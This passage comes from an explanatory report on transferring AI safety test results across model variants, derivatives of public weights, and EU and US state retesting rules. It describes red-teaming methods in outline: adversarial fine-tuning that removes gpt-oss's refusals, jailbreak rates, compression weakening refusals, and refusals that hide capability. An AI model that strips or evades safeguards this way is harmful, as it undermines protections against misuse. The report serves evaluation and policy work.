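Disclosure also attracts criticism, a reason for withholding results that developers are less likely to give. OpenAI measured and published an increase in Luna's errors, which led to a headline that free ChatGPT had made more mistakes. A company that released the same update without a card would have avoided that headline. Readers can reduce this penalty for disclosure by treating a missing result as a reason for concern, instead of assuming that an undocumented update changed nothing.

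## Variants that can be listed and variants that cannot

A developer can avoid transferring results by testing every variant, but only if someone can list them. A set of variants is enumerable if someone who can test the variants can also list them all. A developer's few releases are enumerable. So are the combinations of settings that a product offers, although there may be too many to test them all. The derivatives of a model with public weights are not enumerable, because anyone can make a new one without disclosing it.

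Whether variants can be listed depends on whether the developer can find them all, not on how many there are. A company that lets customers fine-tune a closed model may hold 100,000 customized copies, but it can run a short automated test on each because they are all on its own servers. A model with public weights may have only three known derivatives, but someone could be making a fourth in private. Closed models can also have unlisted derivatives, since a rival can train its own model on their answers.

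### A short list

When there are only a handful of variants, the best plan is to test them all. Each variant then has its own result, and the developer needs only the premises that each result is valid and far enough from the threshold.

Suppose a developer releases a set of ten variants only if all ten pass their tests. If each test passes an unsafe variant at most 5% of the time, the chance of releasing a set that contains one is also at most 5%, because an unsafe variant has to pass its own test before the set can ship. The risk does accumulate with monthly updates, because each update ships after its own test and is another chance to release an unsafe version.

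This rule makes a set of safe variants more likely to fail. If each of ten safe variants has an 80% chance of passing, and the results are independent, all ten pass only 11% of the time. For an 80% chance that all ten pass, each needs about a 98% chance, which requires testing each variant on more tasks.

When the tests need scarce experts, even ten variants may be too many to test. If the variants lie along a scale, such as reasoning effort, the developer can test the two ends and argue that the results cover the levels between them. This works if the property is monotonic, meaning that it changes in only one direction along the scale. If success at hacking never falls as effort rises, the score at the highest level is an upper bound for all the others.

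The assumption fails when the property peaks in the middle. Someone who tested only the first and last of the four Gemma generations in Mitra's study would have missed the third, which was the easiest to attack. Ordering variants by size is no safer, since OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini was better than its larger counterpart at breaking into one simulated network.

A weaker assumption is sometimes enough. Suppose a model has five effort levels and scores 12% at the lowest and 20% at the highest. The developer doesn't know whether the score always rises with effort, but in earlier models it never changed by more than 6 points from one level to the next. The fourth level could then score at most 26%. If the developer also tests the middle level and gets 17%, no level could score above 23%. These figures leave out measurement error, and the 6-point limit is inferred from older models, though the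 developer can check that limit.

Some variants can be listed but don't fall along a scale. If a company writes a different system prompt for each of three customers, there are no extremes to test, so the company has to test all three.

### Settings that multiply

A developer that offered three model sizes, five effort levels, four number formats, three safeguard settings and two tool settings would have 3 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 360 variants. A run of GPT-6.2 Astra on the UK AI Security Institute's harder network typically costs $168. At that price, twelve runs of every variant would cost about $726,000, and twelve runs of each of 20 variants would cost about $40,000.

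The simplest way to run fewer tests is to start from one standard variant and change one setting at a time. This takes 13 tests, one for the standard variant and one for each of the 12 alternatives. However, it misses any effect that appears only when two settings change together. For example, in *Augur*, the larger fine-tuned checkpoint scored highest with the finished application's prompt but 0% with a generic one. A tester who started from a smaller checkpoint and changed the checkpoint and the prompt separately would not have seen that result.

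Software testers often use a pairwise plan instead, in which every setting appears at least once with every setting of every other kind. Here that takes at least 20 tests, because there are 5 × 4 = 20 pairs of effort level and number format, and each test can cover only one pair. The following plan shows that 20 are enough. Each cell is one test and gives the model size, the safeguard setting and whether the model has tools.

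| Effort | 16-bit | 8-bit | 5-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Small, off, no tools | Medium, strict, tools | Large, standard, no tools | Small, off, tools |
| Low | Medium, standard, tools | Large, off, no tools | Small, strict, tools | Medium, standard, no tools |
| Middle | Large, strict, no tools | Small, standard, tools | Medium, off, no tools | Large, strict, tools |
| High | Small, off, tools | Medium, strict, no tools | Large, standard, tools | Small, off, no tools |
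| Highest | Medium, standard, no tools | Large, off, tools | Small, strict, no tools | Medium, standard, tools |

If all 20 tests pass, the developer can conclude that no single setting or pair of settings reliably causes a failure by itself, but not that all 360 variants are safe. For example, the plan never tests the large model in 4-bit format with safeguards off. Ten of the 360 variants have this combination, and the tests would miss a failure that needed all three settings.

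A different set of 20 tests would still miss some combinations of three settings of different kinds. There are 367 such combinations, and each test includes ten, so 20 tests can cover at most 200. Covering all 367 takes at least 60 tests, because size, effort and number format alone have 60 combinations.

One setting can also hide the combined effect of two others. In the plan above, the large model appears in 4-bit format only once, with strict safeguards. If compression had weakened the model's refusals, a safeguard classifier might block the harmful answers, and the system would still pass the test.

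Covering a pair of settings in the tests also does not measure how much that pair affects the score. A full description of how five kinds of setting affect a score, alone and in pairs, has 68 unknown quantities, and 20 scores cannot determine them all. If the effects simply added together, there would be only 13 unknowns, and the developer could use the 20 scores to predict the other 340. The *Augur* result is a reason not to rely on the effects adding in this way.

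It is often better to shorten the list by reasoning before testing anything. For a test of dangerous capability, a developer can normally turn safeguards off, give the model tools and choose the highest effort. Only size and number format then vary, which leaves 12 variants, and the developer can test them all. The results also cover the other 348 variants if tools and effort never lower the score and safeguards never raise it, which a few extra tests at other settings can check. A test of the safeguards needs a different short list because they must stay on.

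### Derivatives of public weights

No full list of variants exists for a model that anyone can download. *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (2026) reports that the sharing site Hugging Face held about 2.56 million model repositories in a 2026 snapshot. Hugging Face (2026) reports that the number had nearly doubled, passing 2 million in 2025.

Counts of derivatives for a single model family differ widely. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that its Qwen models had more than 300,000 derivatives. A Hugging Face report from the same month, quoted by Constellation Research, gives 151,448 for Qwen and 82,506 for Google's models. CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body, notes that the lower Qwen figure covers only Hugging Face, so some of the gap may come from derivatives on other sites. People added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day to Hugging Face in the first seven months of 2026. At that rate, a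 complete list would be missing more than 1,200 derivatives after a week.

The totals also depend on what counts as a derivative. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counts a model only if its maker has declared a parent from a list of about 1,500 well-known models and people have downloaded it more than five times. It excludes copies repackaged for use on personal computers, such as GGUF files. These rules suit the report's purpose of measuring adoption, because re-uploads of popular small models would otherwise swamp the count. For safety, the rules exclude too much, because compression can weaken refusals and a dangerous model can cause harm even if it is downloaded only once.

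Han and Takahashi report that in January 2026, Hugging Face's listings for the small model Llama-3.2-1B included 845 fine-tunes, 617 adapters (small files of extra weights, such as those LoRA produces), 230 quantized copies and 25 merges.

Many derivatives are not made directly from the original. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One of IBM's Granite models had 146 recorded derivatives over five generations. Only 18 were made directly from it (5 fine-tunes and 13 quantized copies), and the other 128 were at least two steps away. The longest lines run to nearly 40 generations. Small changes can add up along such a line without anyone comparing the last model with the first.

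Laufer and colleagues also found that two fine-tunes of the same parent resemble each other more than either resembles the parent. This does not justify using one fine-tune's results for another, because the researchers compared the models' descriptions, such as licence, language and task, and not their behaviour. Two models with identical descriptions can still differ in how readily they comply with harmful requests, as Fraser and colleagues found when they changed only the random seed.

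Derivatives tend to be documented less thoroughly than their parents. A parent's model card is on average about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derivatives' cards contain a phrase saying that software generated them. Han and Takahashi's AI judge found a named training dataset in the documentation of only 362 of the 2,688 small derivatives they collected. For most of the rest, an outsider can't satisfy the premise that they know how the derivative differs from the original.

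Even a perfect search of Hugging Face would not produce a full list of variants. Laufer and colleagues could include only the relationships that makers had recorded. Chae and colleagues point out that an open model's derivatives can include models distilled from its outputs, and that makers rarely disclose such influences in a standard way. Companies and individuals also keep many models private.

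### What a random sample can show

A tester who cannot examine every derivative can draw some at random. If 5% of all the variants on a list would fail a test, the chance that 59 random draws all pass is

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 4.8%.

If 59 randomly drawn variants all pass, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the variants would fail. The number of draws hardly depends on the length of the list, so 59 is enough for 10,000 variants or for a million. This makes sampling attractive for long lists, but a failure rate just under 5% would still mean almost 50,000 failing models in a list of a million.

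| Random draws, all of which pass | Share that would fail, with 95% confidence | Failing variants that could remain among 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | below 5% | up to about 5,000 |
| 299 | below 1% | up to about 1,000 |
| 2,995 | below 0.1% | up to about 100 |

To be 95% confident of finding a single failing variant among 100,000, the tester would have to examine 95,000 of them.

The calculation assumes that the test never passes a variant that should fail. If the test misses half of the failing variants, 59 passes show only that fewer than about 10% should fail. The draws must also be random, so the calculation does not apply to hand-picked collections such as Han and Takahashi's. The conclusion covers only variants that were on the list on the day of the draw.

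The tester also has to decide whether to sample by repository or by download. Drawing every repository with equal probability gives a result about repositories, most of which few people use. In *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse*, only 57,414 models, or 2.24%, had a link to a Space, a public application hosted on Hugging Face, and the most-linked tenth of those accounted for 79.8% of the links. Drawing in proportion to downloads gives a result about downloads, and the mix of models may be quite different. Quantized copies made up most of the direct derivatives in IBM's tree but only 4% of downloads across Hugging Face in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), compared with 21% for models made by supervised fine-tuning.

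Sampling variants in proportion to their use is a reasonable way to estimate which ones ordinary users will encounter. If failing variants make up less than 5% of downloads, someone who chooses a model without regard to safety has less than a 5% chance of getting one.

This gives no protection against a user who wants a failing variant. Such a user can search for words like "uncensored" or "abliterated" instead of drawing at random. As long as one suitable model is easy to find, the chance of getting one is close to 100%, whether there are 5,000 such models or only one. The user can also build a new variant, for instance by fine-tuning away the refusals, and no sample of existing models could have included it.

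### Testing the worst version someone could build

For deliberate misuse, the useful question is how dangerous the worst derivative could be. Before releasing the weights, a developer can try to answer it by making the most dangerous version it can and testing it. If that version stays below the threshold, every derivative that a less capable attacker could make should too, so nobody needs to list them.

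OpenAI did this in 2025 for gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two models with public weights. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that testing a model with public weights should cover a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues report the study in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss-120b to comply with harmful requests and to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking.

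Testing only the released model would not have been enough. On a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the adversarially fine-tuned version scored above the human experts' baseline of about 20%.

Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned versions with OpenAI's o3 to test whether gpt-oss could become dangerous in absolute terms. OpenAI had rated o3, a closed model, below High in both fields. In biology they used a helpful-only version of o3. They also compared the fine-tuned versions with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to see how much the release would add to what attackers could already download.

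| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit biological knowledge | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long-form questions on biological threats | Lower | Within noise of all three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Lower | Significantly higher |
| Professional hacking challenges | Lower | Not compared |
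| Simulated networks, without hints | Both 0% | Not compared |

SecureBio's four outside tests gave similar results. On average, the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access. Adversarial fine-tuning made little difference to hacking performance, because the original model already complied with the test requests and mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon.

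OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field even after this fine-tuning, and the findings contributed to the decision to release the weights. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might slightly increase the biological capabilities available from open models.

The open models in the comparison had no adversarial fine-tuning, so the table probably understates what an attacker could do with them. That makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was, which errs on the side of caution for a developer deciding whether to release it.

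The study also relies on results from one version holding for others. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final checkpoint, which they describe as similar in capability to the final one, and they fine-tuned only the larger model, at its highest reasoning effort. Applying the conclusion to gpt-oss-20b assumes that the smaller model is no more dangerous after the same fine-tuning. That is likely but not certain, as the result for gpt-5-thinking-mini shows. This matters in practice because AI World counts more than 500 public fine-tunes of gpt-oss-20b.

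### When the tester misses the worst case

The tester may not find the worst version, because one failed attempt to make a model dangerous does not show that other attempts would fail. Wallace and colleagues concede that their training data was small and incomplete, that they used simple tools, and that an attacker might gain more by restoring knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. They also left out AI self-improvement, because they considered gpt-oss far from the High threshold in that category and did not expect fine-tuning to change that.

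The objection gets stronger over time because OpenAI cannot recall public weights. The conclusion therefore has to hold against attackers who will have better tools than anyone had in 2025. Changing only the harness moved one Claude model's score on GAIA by 28 points, and an attacker years from now can run old weights in a new harness.

One reply is that the tester has to match plausible attackers, not find the worst version that could exist. OpenAI used its most effective internal techniques, which few attackers could equal, and preparing some of the data took more expertise than a novice would have. This argument is convincing for novices and most criminal groups, but less so for a government with its own AI laboratory. Such a government could probably train a comparable model itself, so it would have less to gain from gpt-oss.

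The tester can also check whether further effort still raises the score. When Wallace and colleagues combined the answers of many copies of the model on a multiple-choice biology test, the score did not improve. Their additional attempts to raise the hacking scores, through training or better selection of actions, added at most four points. Repeated tries did help, but the team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker working in private might accept making that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on a live system probably would not. Restoring the filtered knowledge might not help much either, since o4-mini, which had seen about twice as much biological material in pretraining, did no better on the biology tests. Results like these are evidence that the tester is near the limit of the methods tried, but not that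 future methods would do no better.

In the inequality *a* + *e* + *m* < *T*, *a* is now the score of the most dangerous version the tester could make, and the margin *m* covers the remaining uncertainty about how much better an outsider might do, now or later. The hacking result leaves a lot of room for such improvement, because the fine-tuned model never broke into any of the simulated networks without hints. The biology result leaves less, because the fine-tuned model roughly matched o3 on SecureBio's tests and OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. A developer in that position should expect its conclusion to stop holding sooner, and it cannot withdraw the model when that happens.

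Developers who compare a model with other open models still need a limit on absolute risk. If each release is only slightly more capable than the best open model before it, each can pass the comparison while the best open model gradually reaches a High or Critical level. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend that developers consider absolute as well as added risk.

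## Rules on when a changed model must be tested again

In most of the cases so far, the developer alone decided which tests to repeat after a change. Since 2025, the European Union and three US states have adopted rules that limit this freedom. The EU's rules are the most detailed and include formal criteria for when a model is similar enough to another that the developer can skip part of the work.

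The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", such as the risk of enabling biological attacks or large-scale cyberattacks. The Act presumes this risk if training a model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Companies can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice, whose *Safety & Security Chapter* covers testing. Independent experts drafted the chapter, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could start enforcing the Act's rules for new general-purpose models on August 2, 2026.

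### Which versions count as the model

Under the Code's glossary, one model can have many versions, for example with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. When a company assesses risk, "model" means all the versions that together create the risk. These include at least the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and widely used versions.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, this would probably include the July version in Codex, the August version in ChatGPT, and any helpful-only version that OpenAI kept. A weak early checkpoint that nobody uses would probably not count.

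When a company compares two models, however, "model" means a single version. The company cannot make a model look better by combining one checkpoint's low hacking score with another checkpoint's resistance to jailbreaks.

### When a company must assess a model again

In a full assessment, the company identifies the risks, analyses them with evaluations and other evidence, and decides whether they are acceptable, allowing for a safety margin. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. It must do this before it puts the model on the EU market. It must also send a report to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models. The report must justify the decision to release the model and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

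Measure 7.6 of the Code covers what happens next. A company must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The listed examples are:

- one of the conditions that the company named in advance has occurred
- the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances (what its tools and surroundings allow it to do) have changed materially or will do so
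- people use the model, or build it into products, in materially different ways
- the model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss
- new developments, such as better test methods, suggest that the original assessment was materially wrong.

The second example explicitly includes further post-training, new tools and more computation at run time, so a "pro" setting can require a new assessment even though the weights are the same. The last example can apply to a model that nobody has changed. If the company made the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the new version.

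The Code sets no numerical threshold for "materially", so a company must judge for itself whether, for example, a two-point rise on a hacking test matters, though the AI Office may disagree. Two other rules reduce the reliance on that judgement. Companies must run lighter evaluations at trigger points they set in advance, such as after a certain amount of time or training computation. They must also send an updated report at least every six months for their most capable models. They can skip the six-monthly report if the model has not changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if it qualifies as "similarly safe or safer".

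A company doing a new assessment may reuse any part of an earlier one that is "still appropriate", so it does not have to repeat every test. The Code therefore allows companies to transfer results for all models, and the special exemption only determines which further duties a company can drop.

### The test for a "similarly safe or safer" model

The exemption starts with a safe reference model. A model can serve as one for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

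1. Either it was on the market before the Code's publication, or the company has completed the full assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent the AI Office its report.
2. The company has sufficient knowledge of the model's design, capabilities, propensities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a company's own models, and for others if the company has all the information it would need for a full assessment, including the weights.
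3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risks are unacceptable.

The company then compares the new model with the reference. The new model is similarly safe or safer if:

1. The company foresees no materially different way in which the harm could happen.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference, "within a negligible margin of error", on light benchmarks of general capabilities and of capabilities specific to the risk. The company may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
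3. The company knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially, and has no other grounds to think the risk is higher.

These conditions correspond closely to the four premises for transferring results. The assessment of the reference model supports the first premise, that A's result is valid. Knowledge of the two models supports the second, the benchmarks and the search for known differences support the third, and the safety margin in the decision on the reference model supports the fourth. The third premise is again the weak point, because the Code requires benchmark scores for capabilities but only an absence of known problems for propensities and safeguards.

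A model that qualifies is exempt from some duties but not from others:

| Duty | Other models | Similarly safe or safer models |
|---|---|---|
| Internal assessment before release | Yes | Yes |
| Report to the AI Office | Yes | Yes, with a justification for the exemption |
| Evaluation by independent outsiders | Yes, unless the company cannot find anyone qualified | No |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Yes | No |
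| Updated report every six months | For the most capable models, with exceptions | No |
| Public summary of the report | If needed to assess or reduce risk | No |

The company claims the exemption separately for each risk. A new model might be exempt from outside evaluation for biology but still need it for hacking. The company can skip the six-monthly report only if the model qualifies for the exemption on every risk the company has identified.

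The Code does not define "negligible", and the score increase a company would have to allow depends heavily on its choice of benchmarks. Suppose a company uses ten separate benchmarks of 200 questions each, and the new model and the reference model are equally capable, but one is right and the other wrong on 10% of the questions. The standard error of the difference between their scores on each benchmark is about 2.2 percentage points. To give the new model an 80% chance of passing all ten, the company would have to allow scores up to 4.5 points above the reference model's. With 2,000 questions per benchmark, it would have to allow only 1.4 points.

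If any rise that is not statistically significant counted as negligible, a short benchmark would make the exemption easier to get, because it is less likely to detect a real rise. The Code also requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error, which suggests that uncertainty should count against the exemption. An equivalence test with a small margin would better support a claim that the rise is negligible.

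### Equal scores and new refusal training

Suppose a company has fully assessed version A of a model and then trains version B to refuse more questions about pathogens. B scores the same as A on the light benchmarks.

The company must first decide whether the change calls for a new assessment. If A was so weak in biology that its risk would have been acceptable without refusals, the new training probably does not affect the justification for releasing A. If A was safe enough to release only because of its refusals and classifiers, a change to the refusals directly affects that justification. The company should then assess B before release, though it can reuse the parts of A's assessment that still apply.

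Next, it has to decide whether B qualifies for the exemption. B easily meets the first condition because it can be misused in the same ways as before. The equal scores need more care, since refusals can hide an increase in capability. If A solves 20% of the biology tasks, and B could solve 26% but refuses a quarter of those, B will score 19.5%. The European Commission anticipated this problem. The benchmarks have to follow the Code's evaluation rules, which require that testers have access to the version with the fewest safeguards and the resources to find refusals that artificially lower a score. Testing a helpful-only version of B would probably reveal the higher score, and B would lose the exemption.

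Even if capability is unchanged, the new training could have weakened the safeguards. Suppose B refuses 99% of direct requests, compared with 97% for A, but known jailbreaks succeed 12% of the time on B, compared with 4% on A. A company that has measured the jailbreak rates knows of a difference that could raise the risk, so it cannot claim the exemption. On a literal reading of the rule, a company that has not run the jailbreak test could claim it, because it does not know of the difference.

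Other parts of the Code make that harder. If a company relies on safeguards in deciding to release a model, its own evaluations must test those safeguards under attack, as thoroughly as that reliance warrants. A company that follows this rule would probably find B's weakness. It should use new attacks as well as the ones that failed on A, because old attacks can miss new weaknesses, as Mitra found with Gemma 3.

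### Whether small updates can drift away from the reference

Even if each version passes a comparison with the one before it, small differences can add up until a later version is very different from the first. This can happen under the Code only if a model that received the exemption can serve as the reference for the next one.

The Code does not directly address whether an exempted model can be the reference for a later one. A model released after the Code's publication can be a reference only if the company has completed the "full" assessment for it. Elsewhere, the Code refers to parts of that assessment from which an exempted model was excused, which suggests that an exempted model has not had the full assessment and so cannot be a reference. On this reading, every new model is compared with one that had the full assessment or predates the Code, and can drift from it by no more than a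 single margin.

A company could argue instead that an exempted model has done everything the Code required of it. The company could then use each update as the reference for the next. The stricter reading fits the Code's wording better and is much safer, but the AI Office could remove the doubt by stating it explicitly.

The rules are also weak on older models. A model already on the market when the Code came out can be a reference without any assessment under the Code, as long as nothing suggests its risks are unacceptable. The experts who led the drafting named OpenAI's o3 among the most advanced models at the time. OpenAI could therefore try to use o3 as the reference for a smaller model today, although some of the evidence on o3 is now old. New attack methods or a serious incident could disqualify o3, but only if someone noticed that they applied to it.

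Several clauses limit drift even on the looser reading. A company has to update its report when changes have materially undermined the original justification, even if each change was small. It must also keep monitoring the model after release and review its whole safety framework at least once a year. However, the requirements for a six-monthly report and for outside evaluators' access do not apply to exempted models, so the remaining checks depend largely on the company itself.

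If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another suitable reference for each model that relied on it, or to complete the parts of the assessment that it skipped for that model and accept the duties it had avoided. A company could replace an exempted model before that deadline. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

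If the company finds during the six-month grace period that the exempted model's own risks are unacceptable, it still has to act, for example by adding safeguards or restricting access. The grace period makes most sense when the reason for doubting the reference model may not apply to the exempted one.

### "Substantially modified" models in US state law

Laws in California, New York and Illinois require companies to publish information about a changed model but leave most decisions about testing to the companies.

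The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53 and in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model "or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The report, which can be a system card, must give basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outsiders were involved.

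The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must result from weapons of mass destruction, crimes or cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. If a model became much worse at handling conversations about self-harm, that would matter a great deal to users, but it would not by itself change the model's catastrophic risk.

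The law does not define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer to explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether a model qualifies. This allows companies to adapt their criteria as technology changes, but two companies could make the same update and only one of them might have to report it.

The law also does not require new tests for a modified model. A large developer has to summarize the assessments it carried out under its own framework, and that framework could allow it to rely on an earlier version's results. However, developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company could break this rule by presenting an old checkpoint's scores as measurements of the new version, unless it acted reasonably and in good faith. It would avoid this problem by stating which checkpoint it tested.

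California's timing rule for transparency reports is stricter than some past practice. OpenAI published its comparison of GPT-5's August and October 2025 versions 24 days after the update. If the California law had been in force and the update had counted as a substantial modification, that would have been too late for the report the law requires.

An update can also make a model subject to the law. The threshold for a frontier model is 10²⁶ operations. According to the text of the act in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this total includes any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that the developer later applies. If pretraining took 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations and later reinforcement learning took 0.3 × 10²⁶, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model would cross the threshold.

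New York's law uses the same trigger. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they decide whether a model has been substantially modified. A large developer that breaks its own framework violates the act, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The governor signed the amended act in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

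Illinois goes further by requiring independent safety audits for frontier models. Its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. It also takes effect in January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to mandate such audits. An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, sets January 1, 2028 as the start of the yearly audits and gives auditors access to unredacted documents.

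An auditor with that access could check which checkpoint produced each published result and whether the company followed its own definition of a substantial modification. But in the earlier text, the audit covers compliance with the law rather than the safety of the model, so an auditor could find that a company had fully followed a definition that was too loose.

Anthropic has also proposed that developers publish system cards at release and update them if they substantially modify a model. So Anthropic, at least, broadly accepts the principle. It is harder to decide how much a model must change to count as substantially modified.

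### How companies define the trigger

Company frameworks answer that question in two main ways. Some set a numerical trigger, and others leave the decision to judgement.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company manages severe risks. Before version 3 of the policy, a fourfold rise in effective compute was one trigger for a new assessment. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for improvements in method, so a more efficient training technique counts as additional computation. Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, had a similar trigger at a sixfold rise.

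This kind of trigger prevents small updates from adding up to a large untested change if the company always measures from the last full assessment. Suppose each update raises effective compute by half. After three updates, effective compute is 1.5³, or about 3.4, times its level at the last assessment, and no new assessment is due. The fourth update brings it to about 5.1 times, which passes the fourfold threshold. A company that compared each update only with the previous version would never reach the trigger.

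Effective compute is a poor guide to changes in behaviour. Refusal training uses very little computation compared with pretraining, yet it can change how a model responds to almost every harmful request. Companies can also require a new assessment after a set time, so that many small changes eventually lead to one, but a harmful update can still go out the day after an assessment.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework relied more on judgement. It covered new or updated releases that might plausibly reach a risk threshold that existing safeguards did not address. Its examples included opening a model to fine-tuning, releasing its weights, and small updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability. These criteria track risk better than a count of computation does, because releasing the weights changes the risk without any further training. But a company can discover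 an unexpected gain only if it has already done some testing of the update, so the framework depends on routine light tests.

OpenAI's system cards show some of these lighter triggers in use, such as the 30-point level of concern in biochemistry and the comparison that let OpenAI skip self-improvement tests on the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Both mainly track capability, and neither would catch an update that is equally capable but more likely to go beyond a user's instructions.

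### People who modify someone else's model

Most of these rules do not apply to people who fine-tune public weights. California's duties fall on frontier developers, who must themselves have used, or plan to use, enough computation to reach the threshold. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies another company's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification used a large fraction of the computation that went into training the original.

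Fine-tuning rarely comes close to a retesting threshold based on training computation. Suppose a developer trained a model on 10 trillion tokens, and a customer fine-tunes all of its weights on 15,000 examples of 500 tokens each. The customer trains on 7.5 million tokens and uses less than a millionth of the computation that the developer used. But Fraser and colleagues found that fine-tuning small models on a similar number of examples made them comply with far more unsafe requests.

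A compute test spares hobbyists and small businesses from duties they could not meet, but it does not distinguish harmless changes from dangerous ones. The EU Code partly makes up for this by requiring the original developer to have safeguards that are robust enough, given its release plans, against attacks such as harmful fine-tuning. For public weights, this again means testing the worst version that a plausible attacker could build.

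### The case for exemptions

The strongest argument for exemptions is that expert testers are scarce. The European Commission's Code gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations. Suppose 100 new models a year needed a separate outside evaluation for each of the Code's four specified risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. At 20 business days each, these 400 evaluations would occupy about 32 teams full time. Those teams would have less time for the most capable models, where an undiscovered danger is more likely.

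The drafting experts similarly warned that hundreds of models could exceed the compute threshold within a few years. They wrote the chapter assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. The speaker in the talk *The EU Code of Practice* called the clause on safer models "pretty broad ranging" and said it helps keep the Code focused on the frontier.

The pace of updates also matters. OpenAI released the two October versions of GPT-6 Luna only 16 business days apart, so a 20-business-day outside evaluation of the first version would have ended after OpenAI replaced it. If every update needed an outside evaluation, companies might delay a useful fix or combine many changes into one large update, which would make it harder to tell which change caused a problem.

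The cost to the largest companies is a weaker argument. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Brundage judged that big companies could mostly comply with that draft's most intensive requirements, though he added that this did not make everything fine. He was assessing an earlier draft, but money is rarely the main obstacle for a company that can afford to train a frontier model, because qualified people and time are harder to get.

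### The case against

Critics of an exemption based on light benchmarks can argue that such benchmarks measure too little. For example, quality scores alone did not reveal that Kadadekar's compressed models had stopped refusing some requests. The Code also covers known differences in propensity and safeguards, but it does not require a minimum set of tests for them as part of the comparison.

Light benchmarks can also miss differences in capability. The harder form of SecureBio's virology test showed a gap between o1 and o3, but the easier form did not. Smaller models are natural candidates for the exemption because they usually score lower than larger models in the same family, but gpt-5-thinking-mini did better than gpt-5-thinking on one simulated network. A short set of hacking questions might not have revealed that. The Code requires state-of-the-art benchmarks, which should exclude the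 easiest tests, but a light benchmark may still not resemble the dangerous task.

Outside evaluators sometimes find problems that change the assessment of a model. Apollo Research, for example, advised against releasing an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. Defenders of the exemption can reply that this snapshot belonged to a new frontier model and probably would not have qualified. That is a fair answer for capable new models, but it is less convincing for an update to an existing model, where capability scores may hardly change and the main difference is in behaviour.

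The exemption is also hard for outsiders to examine. A company must justify it to the AI Office, but does not have to publish a summary of the report for an exempted model. Someone who sees no public summary cannot tell whether the company used the exemption or withheld the summary for another reason. Publishing one sentence that named the reference model and the risks covered would let other researchers test the comparison without revealing dangerous information.

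The exemption could remain, and much of the criticism would be answered, if companies ran short jailbreak and behaviour tests on both models before claiming that one is as safe as the other. If jailbreaks succeed 4% of the time on the reference model and 14% on the new version, about 125 independent attempts on each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Automated tests of that size take hours rather than weeks. They would miss subtle changes and rare failures, so a model whose release depends heavily on its safeguards should still have a fuller test.
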